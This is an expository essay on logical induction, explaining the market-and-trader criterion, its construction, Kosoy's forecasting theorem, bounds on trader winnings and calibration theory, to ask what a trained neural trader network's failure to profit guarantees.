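# What inexploitability by a trained trader network certifies

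## Markets, traders and the logical induction criterion

Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical and logical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), gives a criterion for good sequences of probabilities and an algorithm that provably meets it. Both treat each probability as a market price. A sequence meets the criterion if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited money from it at limited risk.

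The algorithm is far too slow to be practical because it has to prevent exploitation by every efficiently computable trading strategy. An obvious shortcut is to keep the market but replace the endless set of traders with a single neural network trained to make money from the prices. If the network still makes none after long training, the prices have passed some kind of test. How much that test proves is disputed, and the answer depends on details of the original construction.

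### Prices and proofs

Logical induction deals with uncertainty about facts that already follow from what one knows. Someone may know which program computes the digits of π and still be unsure whether the 87,653rd digit is a 7 until they calculate it. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty. Under its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1+1=2" implies that it is, so a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2.

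Garrabrant and colleagues study how probabilities change over time instead of requiring them to obey those laws at every moment. On each day $n$, a predictor (which they call a "market") publishes a price $P_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1 for every sentence $\phi$. A price of 0.75 means that the predictor gives the sentence a 75% probability and must be willing to buy or sell, for 75 cents, a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

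Information about which sentences are true comes from a deductive process, which is any computable procedure that publishes a growing list of sentences. The standard example lists, on day $n$, all the theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that have a proof of at most $n$ characters. A "world" assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day $n$ if it makes everything on the list true and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world can be mathematically impossible. For example, until the deductive process lists 1+1=2, there are plausible worlds in which 1+1=2 is false. The definition is deliberately loose because a computer can check any finite part of a world against the list and those rules, but no program can decide in general what is consistent with arithmetic.

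### Traders and exploitation

A trader is a program that takes the day number and outputs a strategy for that day. The strategy is a set of formulas, one per sentence, that give the number of shares to buy (or, if negative, to sell) as a function of all prices up to and including today's. The formulas may use prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and the reciprocal $1/\max(1,x)$, whose denominator is never zero. One strategy in the paper compares the price of $\phi$ with the price of "not not $\phi$". If they differ by $\delta$, it buys $\delta$ shares of the cheaper and sells $\delta$ shares of the more expensive, using no information about whether $\phi$ is true. A trader is efficiently computable if it writes out the strategy for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$.

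Write $T_n[\phi]$ for the number of shares of $\phi$ that the trader buys on day $n$, and $W(\phi)$ for 1 if $\phi$ is true in world $W$ and 0 if it is false. The day's trade is then worth

$$\sum_\phi T_n[\phi]\,\bigl(W(\phi)-P_n(\phi)\bigr)$$

in that world. Adding this up over the days so far gives the trader's net worth in $W$. Now collect the trader's net worth on every day, in every world still plausible on that day. The trader exploits the predictor if those numbers have a floor but no ceiling.

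Suppose the predictor always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Let $t$ be the day on which the deductive process lists the sentence. Before then the trader has at most $50t$ cents at risk, since its shares are worthless in some plausible worlds. From day $t$ on, every plausible world values each share at a dollar, so the trader's net worth grows by 50 cents a day without end, and the trader exploits the predictor. If the predictor instead kept the price at 50 cents for a million days and then moved it to a dollar for good, the same trader would make a lot of money without exploiting it. The definition allows any finite loss, however large, which matters a good deal when using it to interpret a finite training run.

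A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Garrabrant and colleagues take two sentences $\phi$ and $\psi$ such that arithmetic proves "$\phi$ or $\psi$" but proves neither $\phi$ nor $\psi$. A trader buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents, for five dollars in total. Once the deductive process lists "$\phi$ or $\psi$", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least ten dollars. If the prices stay there, the trader can repeat the purchase for ever.

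A predictor meets the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. The criterion is appealing because it ensures that prices eventually reflect any pattern among logical truths that a polynomial-time method can pick out. If the prices never came to reflect such a pattern, some trader could exploit the predictor. Polynomial time is mostly a convenient choice of limit. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that a stricter limit would give "dumber" inductors with better runtimes.

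### Why strategies must be continuous

A trader's strategy for today takes today's prices as input. The algorithm described below chooses those prices by looking at what traders are about to do, so prices and trades depend on each other. Without some restriction, suitable prices may not exist. Let $\chi$ be the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents", and suppose a trader buys $\chi$ when its price is below 50 cents and sells it otherwise. This trader profits at every possible price. If the price is below 50 cents, $\chi$ is true, and the trader has paid less than 50 cents for a share worth a dollar. If the price is 50 cents or more, $\chi$ is false, and the trader has sold a worthless share for at least 50 cents.

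The jump at 50 cents causes the trouble. If the number of shares must vary continuously with the price, then a strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between, and the predictor can choose that price. Garrabrant and colleagues also describe this restriction as letting the trader see prices only to finite precision. All the permitted ingredients of a strategy are continuous, so every formula made from them is continuous too.

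### The construction

The algorithm consists of three subroutines, and the argument about trained traders is largely an argument about which of them one can do without.

MarketMaker takes a single strategy $T_n$ and the past prices, and returns prices for the day. The idea is to start from candidate prices $V$ and raise each price by the number of shares the strategy would buy at those prices, or lower it by the number it would sell, while keeping the result between 0 and 1:

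$$\mathrm{fix}(V)(\phi)=\max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\phi)+T_n(V)[\phi])\bigr).$$

The map adds a number of shares to a price, which makes no economic sense, but it is continuous and sends a finite-dimensional cube of prices into itself. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, it therefore leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the strategy either doesn't trade a given sentence, buys it at one dollar, or sells it at zero, and none of these can make money in any world.

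Brouwer's theorem doesn't show how to find the fixed point, whose coordinates may be irrational. MarketMaker therefore tries sets of rational prices one at a time until it finds one at which the strategy gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in every world. Such a set exists near the fixed point, again because the strategy is continuous. The search takes a lot of computation, but each candidate is easy to check. The bound has to hold under every assignment of true and false, consistent or not, so the strategy's largest possible gain is the sum, over all sentences $\phi$, of the larger of $T_n[\phi](1-P_n(\phi))$ and $-T_n[\phi]P_n(\phi)$.

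The sum $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots$ never exceeds 1, so the trader's gains over all time stay below one dollar and it does not exploit the predictor. This is the MarketMaker inexploitability lemma. The lemma assumes little about the trader, which need not be efficient, and MarketMaker does not use the deductive process.

The lemma covers only that one trader. Suppose the trader buys one share of "1+1=3" every day. To keep its gain on day $n$ within $2^{-n}$ in worlds where the sentence is true, MarketMaker has to set the price at $1-2^{-n}$ or higher. Suppose a second trader sells one share a day at the same prices. While worlds in which 1+1=3 remain plausible, its loss in those worlds is at most $2^{-n}$ on day $n$, so less than a dollar in total. Once the deductive process refutes the sentence, the seller owes nothing on any share and gains almost a dollar a day forever. MarketMaker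 has kept the buyer from exploiting the market, as the lemma guarantees, but the seller, a trader of the simplest kind, exploits it.

Budgeter and TradingFirm close this gap. Budgeter takes a trader and a whole number of dollars $b$, and produces a version of the trader that can never be more than $b$ dollars down in any plausible world. Each day it compares what the trader's order could lose in each plausible world with the budget remaining in that world, and scales down the whole order to fit. If the budget is two dollars, and in some plausible world the trader has already lost 1.50 and its order could lose another two dollars, Budgeter cuts the order to a quarter of its size. If the original trader's losses ever reach $b$ in a plausible world, the budgeted version stops trading from the next day on. A trader whose losses never reach $b$ trades exactly as before. An exploiting trader has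 limited losses by definition, so some large enough budget leaves it unchanged.

TradingFirm then merges all efficient traders into one. It goes through every pair of a computer program and a polynomial, runs the program on input $n$ for the number of steps the polynomial allows, and uses the output if it is a valid strategy. If not, that pair makes no trade. Every efficiently computable trader turns up somewhere on this list. On day $n$ TradingFirm takes the first $n$ traders, gives trader $k$ each possible budget $b$, multiplies the resulting orders by $2^{-k-b}$, and adds everything together. (The sum over budgets looks infinite, but a big enough budget never binds, so the tail collapses into a single term.)

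If trader $k$ exploits the predictor with budget $b$, then TradingFirm does too, because it collects a fixed fraction $2^{-k-b}$ of that trader's unlimited gains, while its losses from all the other traders total at most $\sum_{k,b} b\,2^{-k-b}=2$ dollars. Without the budgets, one reckless trader's losses could wipe out a good trader's winnings.

The full algorithm runs TradingFirm on the price history each day and passes the combined strategy to MarketMaker. MarketMaker limits TradingFirm's total gains to at most one dollar, so TradingFirm does not exploit the predictor, and therefore no efficiently computable trader does. This last step depends on TradingFirm, because MarketMaker works the same way whether the strategy it receives represents every efficient trader or only one.

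Adding the dollar and the two dollars gives a limit of $3\cdot2^{k+b}$ dollars on what trader number $k$, with a budget of $b$ dollars, can take from this predictor. For trader number 40 with a budget of three dollars, the limit is about 26 trillion dollars. The guarantee is universal, but it can be extremely loose for any particular trader.

### One network in place of the crowd

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm's runtime as "abysmal", and near the end of the paper they sketch an experiment that needs less computation. It would use gradient descent or another standard approximation to find roughly stable prices for a collection of constant- and linear-time traders in a limited domain. Whether the result would learn to respect logical patterns is an empirical question that, they write, "remains to be tested".

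In the version at issue here, the trader is a neural network whose layers and connections are fixed and whose weights are trained to increase its winnings. It takes in a chosen set of past and present prices and outputs a number of shares for each of a chosen set of sentences. Shares in unsettled sentences have no agreed value yet, so how to measure winnings is a design choice. One candidate is the trader's lowest net worth across plausible worlds. The predictor can solve for prices that deny the network a profit, as MarketMaker does, or it can be a second network trained to keep the trader's winnings down.

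Such a trader is legal under the original rules, at least if it uses rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes $\max(0,\ w_1x_1+\dots+w_mx_m+c)$, where the $x_i$ are its inputs, the $w_i$ are its weights and $c$ is a constant. With rational weights, which include the floating-point numbers used in actual computers, this requires only rational numbers, addition, multiplication and a maximum, all of which the rules permit. The notation for strategies also allows named intermediate results, so the formula for a network need be no longer, roughly, than a description of the network. With its weights frozen, a ReLU network of fixed size is an efficiently computable trader, provided that picking out the sentences it trades and the prices it reads is quick.

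*Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) proves that ReLU networks compute exactly the continuous piecewise-linear functions. A network of depth at most $\lceil\log_2(d+1)\rceil+1$ is enough for any such function of $d$ inputs, though it may need very many units. Garrabrant and colleagues mention piecewise-linear strategies as an acceptable variation on their definition. ReLU networks of all sizes would together give roughly that class of strategies, and a single fixed architecture gives only a subset. Networks with smooth units such as sigmoids use exponentials, which are not among the operations the definition allows, but these networks are still continuous, as the fixed-point argument requires.

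The slope of a ReLU jumps at zero, so the weights that gradient descent produces can depend discontinuously on old prices. This does no harm, because by day $n$ the old prices are fixed numbers and only today's are undetermined. TradingFirm also reads the price history before it produces a strategy. But the trainer must settle the weights for day $n$ before the predictor sets that day's prices. If the trainer could keep optimising the weights against those prices, the network could switch from buying to selling at a single price, and the problem with $\chi$ would return.

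### Three guarantees

When a network trained in this way fails to profit, there are three different things one might conclude.

The one-trader guarantee is that this particular trader, including every change that training makes to it, does not exploit the predictor. If the predictor finds its prices with MarketMaker, the guarantee is a theorem, and it holds throughout training, however bad the training is. If the predictor is itself a trained network, the $2^{-n}$ bound is no longer guaranteed, and the trader's actual winnings have to be measured.

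The architecture-wide guarantee is the much stronger claim that no setting of the network's weights gives a trader that exploits the predictor. A network with one weight $w$ that buys $w$ shares of "1+1=3" each day shows the difference. With $w=1$ it is the buyer from the earlier example, whose profits MarketMaker keeps below a dollar. With $w=-1$ it is a seller that exploits the same prices. In a network this small, the buyer's mounting losses after the refutation would presumably lead training to push the weight below zero, and MarketMaker would then lower the price to near zero. It is much less clear whether training would do as well with a million weights.

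The universal guarantee is the logical induction criterion, under which no efficiently computable trader exploits the predictor. It implies the architecture-wide guarantee for any network of the kind described above, because each setting of the weights is an efficiently computable trader. The architecture-wide guarantee does not quite imply the one-trader guarantee for a network in training, because the network's weights change and it may profit where every fixed setting would break even.

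The dispute is over which of these guarantees a training run supports.

### What people have built

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a system that trains a predictor in this way against the full criterion. In related work, Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used linear programming to compute the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against language models' forecasts about stock returns. They found substantial incoherence but did not train a trader. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) addresses a parallel question in sequence prediction, which is how far the guarantees of an ideal Bayesian predictor hold for a learned architecture that only approximates it.

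The work closest to the proposal is *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a small trader network. The model's probability of answering "yes" to a question served as its price. The trader divided a fixed stake among eight candidate bets. Four were genuine, such as a bet on a claim and its negation when the two prices did not add up to one. The other four were decoys that could never guarantee a profit. The trader saw only prices and surface features such as shared words. Training rewarded the trader for guaranteed profit and penalised the model both for that profit and for wrong answers on known facts.

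Over four runs, the trader learned to put about 75% of its stake on genuine bets, up from about half. The profit available from negation bets fell to 0.000. Bets on the same claim in two question formats still yielded 0.041 per unit staked, compared with roughly 0.1 for the untrained model.

So a learned trader can find inconsistencies without being told where they are, and training against it can remove many of them. But these bets involve two prices at a time and are settled immediately by logic alone. The setup has no deductive process, sequence of days or running net worth, so nothing in it corresponds to exploitation as Garrabrant and colleagues define it. Evidence about the proposal itself has to come from theorems and from related work like this.

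## The view that a smaller class of traders gives the same kind of guarantee

Despite its name, the universal guarantee covers only polynomial-time traders, and a trader that needs more than polynomial time may still exploit the predictor. The case for a network trader is that every guarantee of this kind holds against some traders and not others, so replacing the polynomial-time traders with a neural network only makes the class smaller.

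The class of traders needs some limit, because every predictor that a computer can run is exploited by some slow trader. Take the sentence $\chi$ again, "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A trader with enough time can run the predictor's algorithm before trading starts and learn today's price in advance. It then places a flat order to buy one share if the price will be below 50 cents and to sell one if not. A flat order doesn't vary with the price, so it is continuous and allowed, and this one gains at least 50 cents every time. If the trader waits for the deductive process to settle each bet before placing the next, it never has more than 50 cents at risk.

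Garrabrant and colleagues limit traders to polynomial time, but they write that their framework is "not wedded to this definition". Their example of a stricter rule is a time limit proportional to $n^2$. They like polynomial time for its closure properties. For instance, if one polynomial-time program calls another, the whole still runs in polynomial time, which helps in proofs that build a trader from several parts. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, calls the choice "not crucial to the definition". Restricting the class to traders that a billion-parameter network can represent is then a small further change.

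The construction still works after that step. Suppose a computer stores each of the network's parameters in 8 bits. The network then has a finite number of parameter settings, each of which is a trader. One can list them all, give each a budget, add up their orders with positive weights, and pass the total to MarketMaker. The same proof as before then proves the architecture-wide guarantee, and it is slightly easier because a finite list lets every trader take part from the first day.

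Each good property of logical inductors must be checked separately to see whether it carries over to a smaller class of traders. To prove that an inductor has a property, one usually describes a trader that would profit if the property failed. Suppose a fast program generates one theorem a day, each with a proof so long that the deductive process won't list the theorem for years. A logical inductor learns to price each theorem near a dollar on the day it appears, because otherwise a trader could keep buying them cheaply. If some setting of the network can recognise these theorems, buy them below 99 cents and keep its unsettled bets within a budget, then a predictor with the architecture-wide guarantee must eventually charge about 99 cents or more. If no setting can do this, the guarantee doesn't cover those theorems. Critics reply that a finite list of traders gives up almost all of the theory's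 results, but the results that matter for a given use may be among those that remain.

### Kosoy's theorem

Vanessa Kosoy, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proved a version of the result in which polynomial time plays no part. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, deals with observations that arrive one after another instead of with logic. After each observation a forecaster (her word for the predictor) gives a probability distribution $\mu$ over the entire infinite sequence of observations. A gambler (her word for a trader) chooses a bet $\beta$, which pays $\beta(\mu,x)$ if the sequence turns out to be $x$. The gambler pays a fee equal to the bet's expected payout under $\mu$, so its net gain is

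$$\beta(\mu,x)-\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mu}\bigl[\beta(\mu,x')\bigr].$$

If the forecaster's probabilities are right, every bet is fair. As in logical induction, the bet has to depend continuously on the forecast.

The forecaster dominates a gambler if the gambler can't make an infinite profit without risking infinite debt. More exactly, for any sequence of observations, if the lowest total that the gambler's bets could still come to stays above some fixed number at all times, the highest must stay below some fixed number. Kosoy proves that for any countable family of gamblers (one that can be arranged in a numbered list), some forecaster dominates every member. She sets no limit on how long the gamblers take to compute their bets. Networks of a given shape with rational weights form a countable family, and those that fit in a real computer form a finite one, so the theorem applies to both.

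The proof begins with one gambler. Kosoy uses a theorem related to Brouwer's to show that, for any bet, some forecast puts all of its probability on the sequences where the bet pays most. The fee then equals the bet's largest possible payout, so the gambler can't come out ahead. With a single coin toss, either the forecast is certain of the side on which the bet pays more, or it is at a probability where the bet pays the same on both sides. To handle many gamblers, Kosoy caps their budgets and combines them into one gambler using positive weights, much as Budgeter and TradingFirm do.

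What dominance achieves depends on which gamblers are in the family. Kosoy chooses hers to enforce what she calls incomplete models, which describe one regularity in the world and leave everything else open. In one example, every second bit in a stream repeats the bit before it, while the other bits may follow any pattern, including one too complex for the forecaster to learn. She constructs gamblers that profit when the repeats occur and the forecast neglects them. A forecaster that dominates those gamblers comes to expect the repeats. In another of her models, the only constraint is that each of three possible observations always has a probability of at least 10%, as happens when a noisy sensor gives a random reading 30% of the time. Kosoy first decides which regularities the forecaster has to learn, then includes the gamblers needed to enforce them. Someone who picks a network architecture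 because it can represent certain betting strategies does something similar, but has much less control over what is in the class.

### A limit on winnings

Dominance by itself sets no figure on what a gambler can win before the forecaster catches up. Keeping track of the sums in Kosoy's proof does give a figure, as she pointed out in an online exchange in 2017. Suppose that up to time $m$ gambler $k$'s worst possible total has always stayed above $-b$ dollars. Then its best possible total up to time $m$ is at most

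$$\frac{\sum_{j,c}\xi(j)\,\zeta(c)\,c}{\xi(k)\,\sum_{c>b}\zeta(c)}.$$

Here $\xi(j)$ is the prior weight of gambler $j$, the size of its part in the merged gambler. Each gambler appears in many versions with different budgets, and $\zeta(c)$ is the weight of the version that can lose at most $c$ dollars. The numerator is the most that all the versions of all the gamblers could lose together. The denominator is gambler $k$'s weight times the weight of the budgets above $b$, which never restrict that gambler.

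The forecaster prevents the merged gambler from making any profit. Whatever gambler $k$'s part wins, the other parts must have lost, and they can't lose more than the numerator. Dividing by the size of gambler $k$'s part gives the limit. (This assumes that every gambler takes part from the start. If gambler $k$ joins late, its earlier winnings escape the limit.)

The limit of $3\cdot2^{k+b}$ dollars for Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm comes from the same reasoning, with weights that halve at each step. Kosoy's proof uses weights that shrink more slowly, $\xi(k)=1/(k+1)^2$ and $\zeta(c)=1/c^3$. With these, gambler number 40 can win at most about \$114,000 if its losses stay below three dollars, compared with 26 trillion dollars under the halving weights. The weights must add up to a finite total, so they can't be large for every gambler. Kosoy notes that Bayesian inference has the same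 feature, since the time it takes to learn a hypothesis depends on its prior probability. One reply in the online discussion *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper* defends giving simple traders more weight, using the usual Occam's razor argument that traders with short descriptions should be more useful.

### A thousand parameters, and a billion

Kosoy gives no figures for neural networks. The calculation below is an illustration and comes from none of the papers.

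A network with 1,000 parameters of 8 bits each has 8,000 bits of weights, so it has $2^{8000}$ possible settings. Suppose each setting is a trader and a one-dollar fund is split equally among them, so that each starts with $2^{-8000}$ dollars, its prior weight. Each trader stakes a share of its current wealth on each bet, so it can't lose more than it has. For simplicity, suppose also that each bet settles before the next one. The predictor sets prices at which the fund as a whole can't gain, so the fund never holds more than a dollar. Since no trader's wealth can be negative, no single trader can have more than a dollar either, and so none can multiply its starting money by more than $2^{8000}$.

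This is an absurd sum of money, but wealth that a trader keeps reinvesting grows exponentially, so its logarithm is the more sensible measure. The natural logarithm of $2^{8000}$ is $8000\times0.693$, or about 5,545 nats, where a gain of one nat multiplies wealth by $e\approx2.718$. Over a million bets, that allows about 0.0055 nats per bet.

To see what this means for the quality of the prices, suppose that the predictor charges 50 cents for a share in each of a million events and that 55% of them happen. A trader that has noticed can stake a tenth of its wealth each time. It multiplies its wealth by 1.1 on 55% of the bets and by 0.9 on the rest, for an average gain of

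$$0.55\ln 1.1+0.45\ln 0.9\approx0.0050\ \text{nats},$$

which is just within the limit. If 56% of the events happen, the best stake is 12% of the trader's wealth and earns 0.0072 nats per bet, which the limit rules out. So the predictor can be five percentage points off on every one of the million bets, in a way that a thousand-parameter network could spot, but it can't be six points off. Over ten million bets the error it can keep up falls below two points. This is a real guarantee about finite performance, and a fairly good one.

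The limit is much looser with a billion parameters at 16 bits each. These take up 16 billion bits, so the limit is about 11.1 billion nats, or 11,090 nats per bet over a million bets. A trader that stakes everything at even odds and always wins gains only 0.69 nats per bet, so for such bets the limit rules out nothing until there have been 16 billion of them, one for each bit of the weights. Lowering the limit to 0.0055 nats per bet would take two trillion bets.

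Giving every parameter setting equal prior weight is the worst choice for a network this size. Suppose a profitable strategy needs a billion-parameter network to run, but a million bits are enough to describe the parameters. A prior that favours short descriptions could give that setting a weight of around $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, and after 125 million bets the limit would then be 0.0055 nats per bet. The guarantee for a large network therefore depends on the hope that the strategies worth guarding against are much simpler than the network.

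### The sum that training leaves out

All of these figures depend on the predictor pricing against the whole fund. For the thousand-parameter network, that means adding up the orders of about $10^{2408}$ traders before setting each price, which is infeasible, and training doesn't attempt it. Training adjusts a single setting of the weights step by step, so a run of a million steps visits about a million settings, and the predictor prices against each one only briefly. Once training has moved on, a setting's orders no longer affect the prices, and it could start to profit again if anyone went back to it.

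The theorem and the bound therefore support the architecture-wide guarantee only for a predictor that nobody can build at any interesting size. For the predictor one can build, they support only the one-trader guarantee. Extending that guarantee to the whole architecture requires a separate argument that training would have found a profitable setting if there were one. The reply in *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper* is optimistic about this in the long run. It predicts that mathematicians will eventually describe a large natural class of problems on which gradient descent provably comes close to the best possible network, and that logical induction will also turn out to have efficient analogues.

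A compromise is to keep a population of frozen networks, for example a thousand, and price against all of them together. The same reasoning applies with prior weights of one in a thousand, so no member of the population can gain more than $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, however long the betting goes on. This limit is tight but covers only those thousand strategies.

Setting prices against even a short list of traders may be hard. According to the post *On the computational feasibility of forecasting using gamblers*, Bayesian inference is efficient with a modest number of efficient hypotheses, but computing a dominant forecaster seems intractable even with a modest number of efficient gamblers. The hard part is finding the fixed point when a forecast covers many connected events. With a single yes-or-no question per day, there is only one price to find, and a computer can find it quickly by repeatedly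 halving the range that contains it.

### Guarantees that name their class

Theoretical computer scientists who study prediction have long derived useful theorems from guarantees that hold only against a stated class of tests. This is perhaps the best evidence that limiting the class does not make a guarantee inferior.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, consider a program that gives each patient $i$ a probability $\tilde p_i$ of surviving for five years. Nature supplies the real outcome $o^*_i$, which is 1 if the patient survives and 0 if not. One can also simulate an outcome $\tilde o_i$ by tossing a coin that comes up 1 with probability $\tilde p_i$. A distinguisher is an algorithm $A$ that receives a patient and an outcome, in some versions with information about the predictor, and answers 1 or 0. For a class $\mathcal{A}$ of distinguishers and a tolerance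 $\varepsilon$, the predictor is outcome indistinguishable if every $A$ in $\mathcal{A}$ satisfies

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(i,o^*_i;\tilde p)=1]-\Pr[A(i,\tilde o_i;\tilde p)=1]\bigr|\le\varepsilon.$$

In other words, no test in the class can tell real patients' outcomes from the ones that the predictor made up.

Dwork and colleagues explain why one might settle for this by describing a world in which every outcome is fixed in advance. Half of the patients will survive and half won't, but no efficient computation can tell the two groups apart. A predictor that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival is wrong about each of them, yet it passes every efficient test. For anyone limited to efficient computation, no other description of the world is better.

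The definition comes in four strengths, which differ in what the distinguisher can access. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing the program. The board may see only patients and outcomes, see each patient's prediction as well, query the program about patients of its own choosing, or read the code. In the first two cases, if every distinguisher is a circuit of size $s$, a predictor of size $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ is enough to satisfy all of them, however complicated nature is. With queries or code, the required size rises steeply, and under plausible assumptions about computational complexity it can't be kept polynomial in both $s$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The guarantee therefore depends on the distinguishers' access as well as their computing time, so the choice of inputs is as much a part of a class of network traders as the number of parameters.

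A board that sees the predictions is, in effect, checking for multicalibration, a notion from research on algorithmic fairness. A predictor is calibrated if about 60% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 60% turn out positive. It is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if this also holds within each group, for example among patients with a particular medical history. Dwork and colleagues prove that passing the board's tests implies multicalibration, and vice versa, when the classes of tests and groups are closely matched.

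### What a decision maker gets

People who rely on a forecast mostly want to know whether they can safely act on it. In their survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and being without it in the rain incurs a loss of 0.9. If the forecast is right, it is best to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Other people have different losses and therefore different thresholds, which the forecaster doesn't know.

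Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, prove that one predictor can serve all of these people. Fix a family of losses $\ell$ and a class $\mathcal{C}$ of decision rules, each of which maps the details $x$ of a case straight to an action $c(x)$. Let $k_\ell(p)$ be the best action when the true probability is $p$. If the predictor $\tilde p$ passes a certain set of tests to within $\varepsilon$, then for every loss in the family

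$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(y,k_\ell(\tilde p(x)))\bigr]\le\min_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(y,c(x))\bigr]+\varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is the real outcome. Acting on the predictions as if they were true costs at most $\varepsilon$ more, on average, than the best rule in the class.

The proof takes a few lines. Imagine first that the outcomes really do come from the predictor's probabilities. The predictions are then exactly right, so no rule $c$ can do better than acting on them, and the difference

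$$\ell(y,c(x))-\ell(y,k_\ell(\tilde p(x)))$$

is at least zero on average. This difference is itself something one can test, and the theorem's tests are these differences, one for each loss and each rule. If the average hardly changes when real outcomes replace the simulated ones, then it is at least $-\varepsilon$ in the real world too. A rule outside $\mathcal{C}$ may still do much better. But somebody who would otherwise have picked a rule from $\mathcal{C}$ gives up almost nothing by trusting the forecast. A predictor with the architecture-wide guarantee might offer its users something similar, with a class that depends on the network.

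### How large a class to want

The link to trading becomes explicit in a definition that Gopalan and Hu put at the centre of their survey. For a class $W$ of functions from prices to numbers between $-1$ and 1, the weighted calibration error of a predictor $p$ is

$$\max_{w\in W}\Bigl|\mathbb{E}\bigl[w(p(x))\,(y-p(x))\bigr]\Bigr|.$$

This has the same form as the value of a day's trade in logical induction. One can read $w(p(x))$ as the number of shares a trader buys at price $p(x)$, and $y-p(x)$ as its gain on each share. The error is then the most that any trader in $W$, or one making the opposite trades, could earn per round against this fixed predictor, which is the predictor's exploitability relative to $W$.

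The largest possible $W$, which allows every bounded function, gives the expected calibration error. This is the most popular measure in practice, but it has awkward faults that keep it from being the best one. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two equally common cases, one always negative and the other always positive. A predictor that says 50% for both is perfectly calibrated. If it instead says 49.999% for one and 50.001% for the other, the error jumps from zero to almost one half, because a trader can now tell the cases apart by their price. The number of samples needed to estimate this error can also grow with the number of possible cases.

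Both problems disappear if $W$ contains only functions whose slope is at most 1, so that a small change in the price makes only a small change in the order. The error after the nudge is then tiny. Logical induction excludes the same sort of trader for a different reason. It requires traders to be continuous so that stable prices exist. The smaller class also helps a predictor that has to set prices round by round. Over $T$ rounds, no method can keep the total expected calibration error down to the order of $\sqrt T$, but some methods can do this for some of the newer measures.

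A class of traders can be too small. A predictor that announces the average rate of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, so no trader that looks only at the price can profit from it, yet it is nearly useless. Traders that also look at the season or the air pressure can profit from it, and multicalibration includes such traders through its groups. Researchers have not settled on one best class. No known measure of calibration error has all four properties that Gopalan and Hu would like: keeping calibration's value to decision makers, being easy to estimate, tolerating small changes in the predictions, and extending beyond yes-or-no outcomes.

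The algorithms in this field rely on an assumption that a trained trader may not satisfy. Gopalan and colleagues build their predictor using a "weak learner", a subroutine that searches $\mathcal{C}$ for a function correlated with the predictor's errors. They assume that it finds one whenever the class contains a function whose correlation is above some threshold, and otherwise reports that there is none. The algorithm corrects the predictor after each find and stops when the weak learner finds nothing. Given the assumption, this proves that no function in the class has a correlation above the threshold. A network's failure to make money after long training proves the same thing only if its training satisfies a similar assumption.

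## The view that the guarantee rests on including every efficient trader

The case against a fixed network starts from how Garrabrant and colleagues prove their results. They sort the good properties of logical inductors into twelve groups, from convergence to trust in one's own future beliefs, and derive them from the logical induction criterion. A typical proof relies on a trader that would profit if the property failed, so the proof no longer works if that trader is excluded from the class. The prices may still have the property for some other reason.

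How much a network would lose therefore depends on what these traders have to do, which varies a great deal between theorems.

### Convergence

By the convergence theorem, the price of every sentence converges to a limit. If the price of $\phi$ did not converge, then for some $p$ and $\varepsilon > 0$ it would be below $p-\varepsilon$ on infinitely many days and above $p+\varepsilon$ on infinitely many others. The obvious trader buys when the price is low and sells when it is high. If $p$ is 50 cents and $\varepsilon$ is 10 cents, it makes at least 20 cents per share on every round trip, without needing to know whether $\phi$ is true.

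This trader isn't continuous, because it jumps from buying to not buying at a single price. It can also take on too much risk. Suppose the price stays low for 10 days and then high for 10, then low for 100 days and high for 100, then 1,000 and so on. A trader that buys a share every day the price is low makes money on each cycle but risks more on the next. Its plausible net worth has no lower bound, so it does not exploit the predictor.

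Garrabrant and colleagues repair both faults by having the trader keep track of its holdings $h$, which always stay between zero and one share. On day $n$ it trades

$$T_n[\phi]=(1-h_{n-1})\,L(P_n(\phi))-h_{n-1}\,H(P_n(\phi)).$$

Here $L$ is a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 as the price falls from $p-\varepsilon/2$ to $p-\varepsilon$, and $H$ is a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 as the price rises from $p+\varepsilon/2$ to $p+\varepsilon$. The trader fills up to one share when the price is low and sells out when it is high. Each fraction of a share changes hands at a price at least $\varepsilon/2$ on the profitable side of $p$, so after $n$ days the trader's cash is at least

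$$-p+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_{i\le n}\bigl|T_i[\phi]\bigr|.$$

If the price swings forever, the trader's holdings keep going from zero to one and back, and the sum grows without limit. The trader is never down more than $p$ dollars, so it exploits the predictor. A logical inductor's prices must therefore converge.

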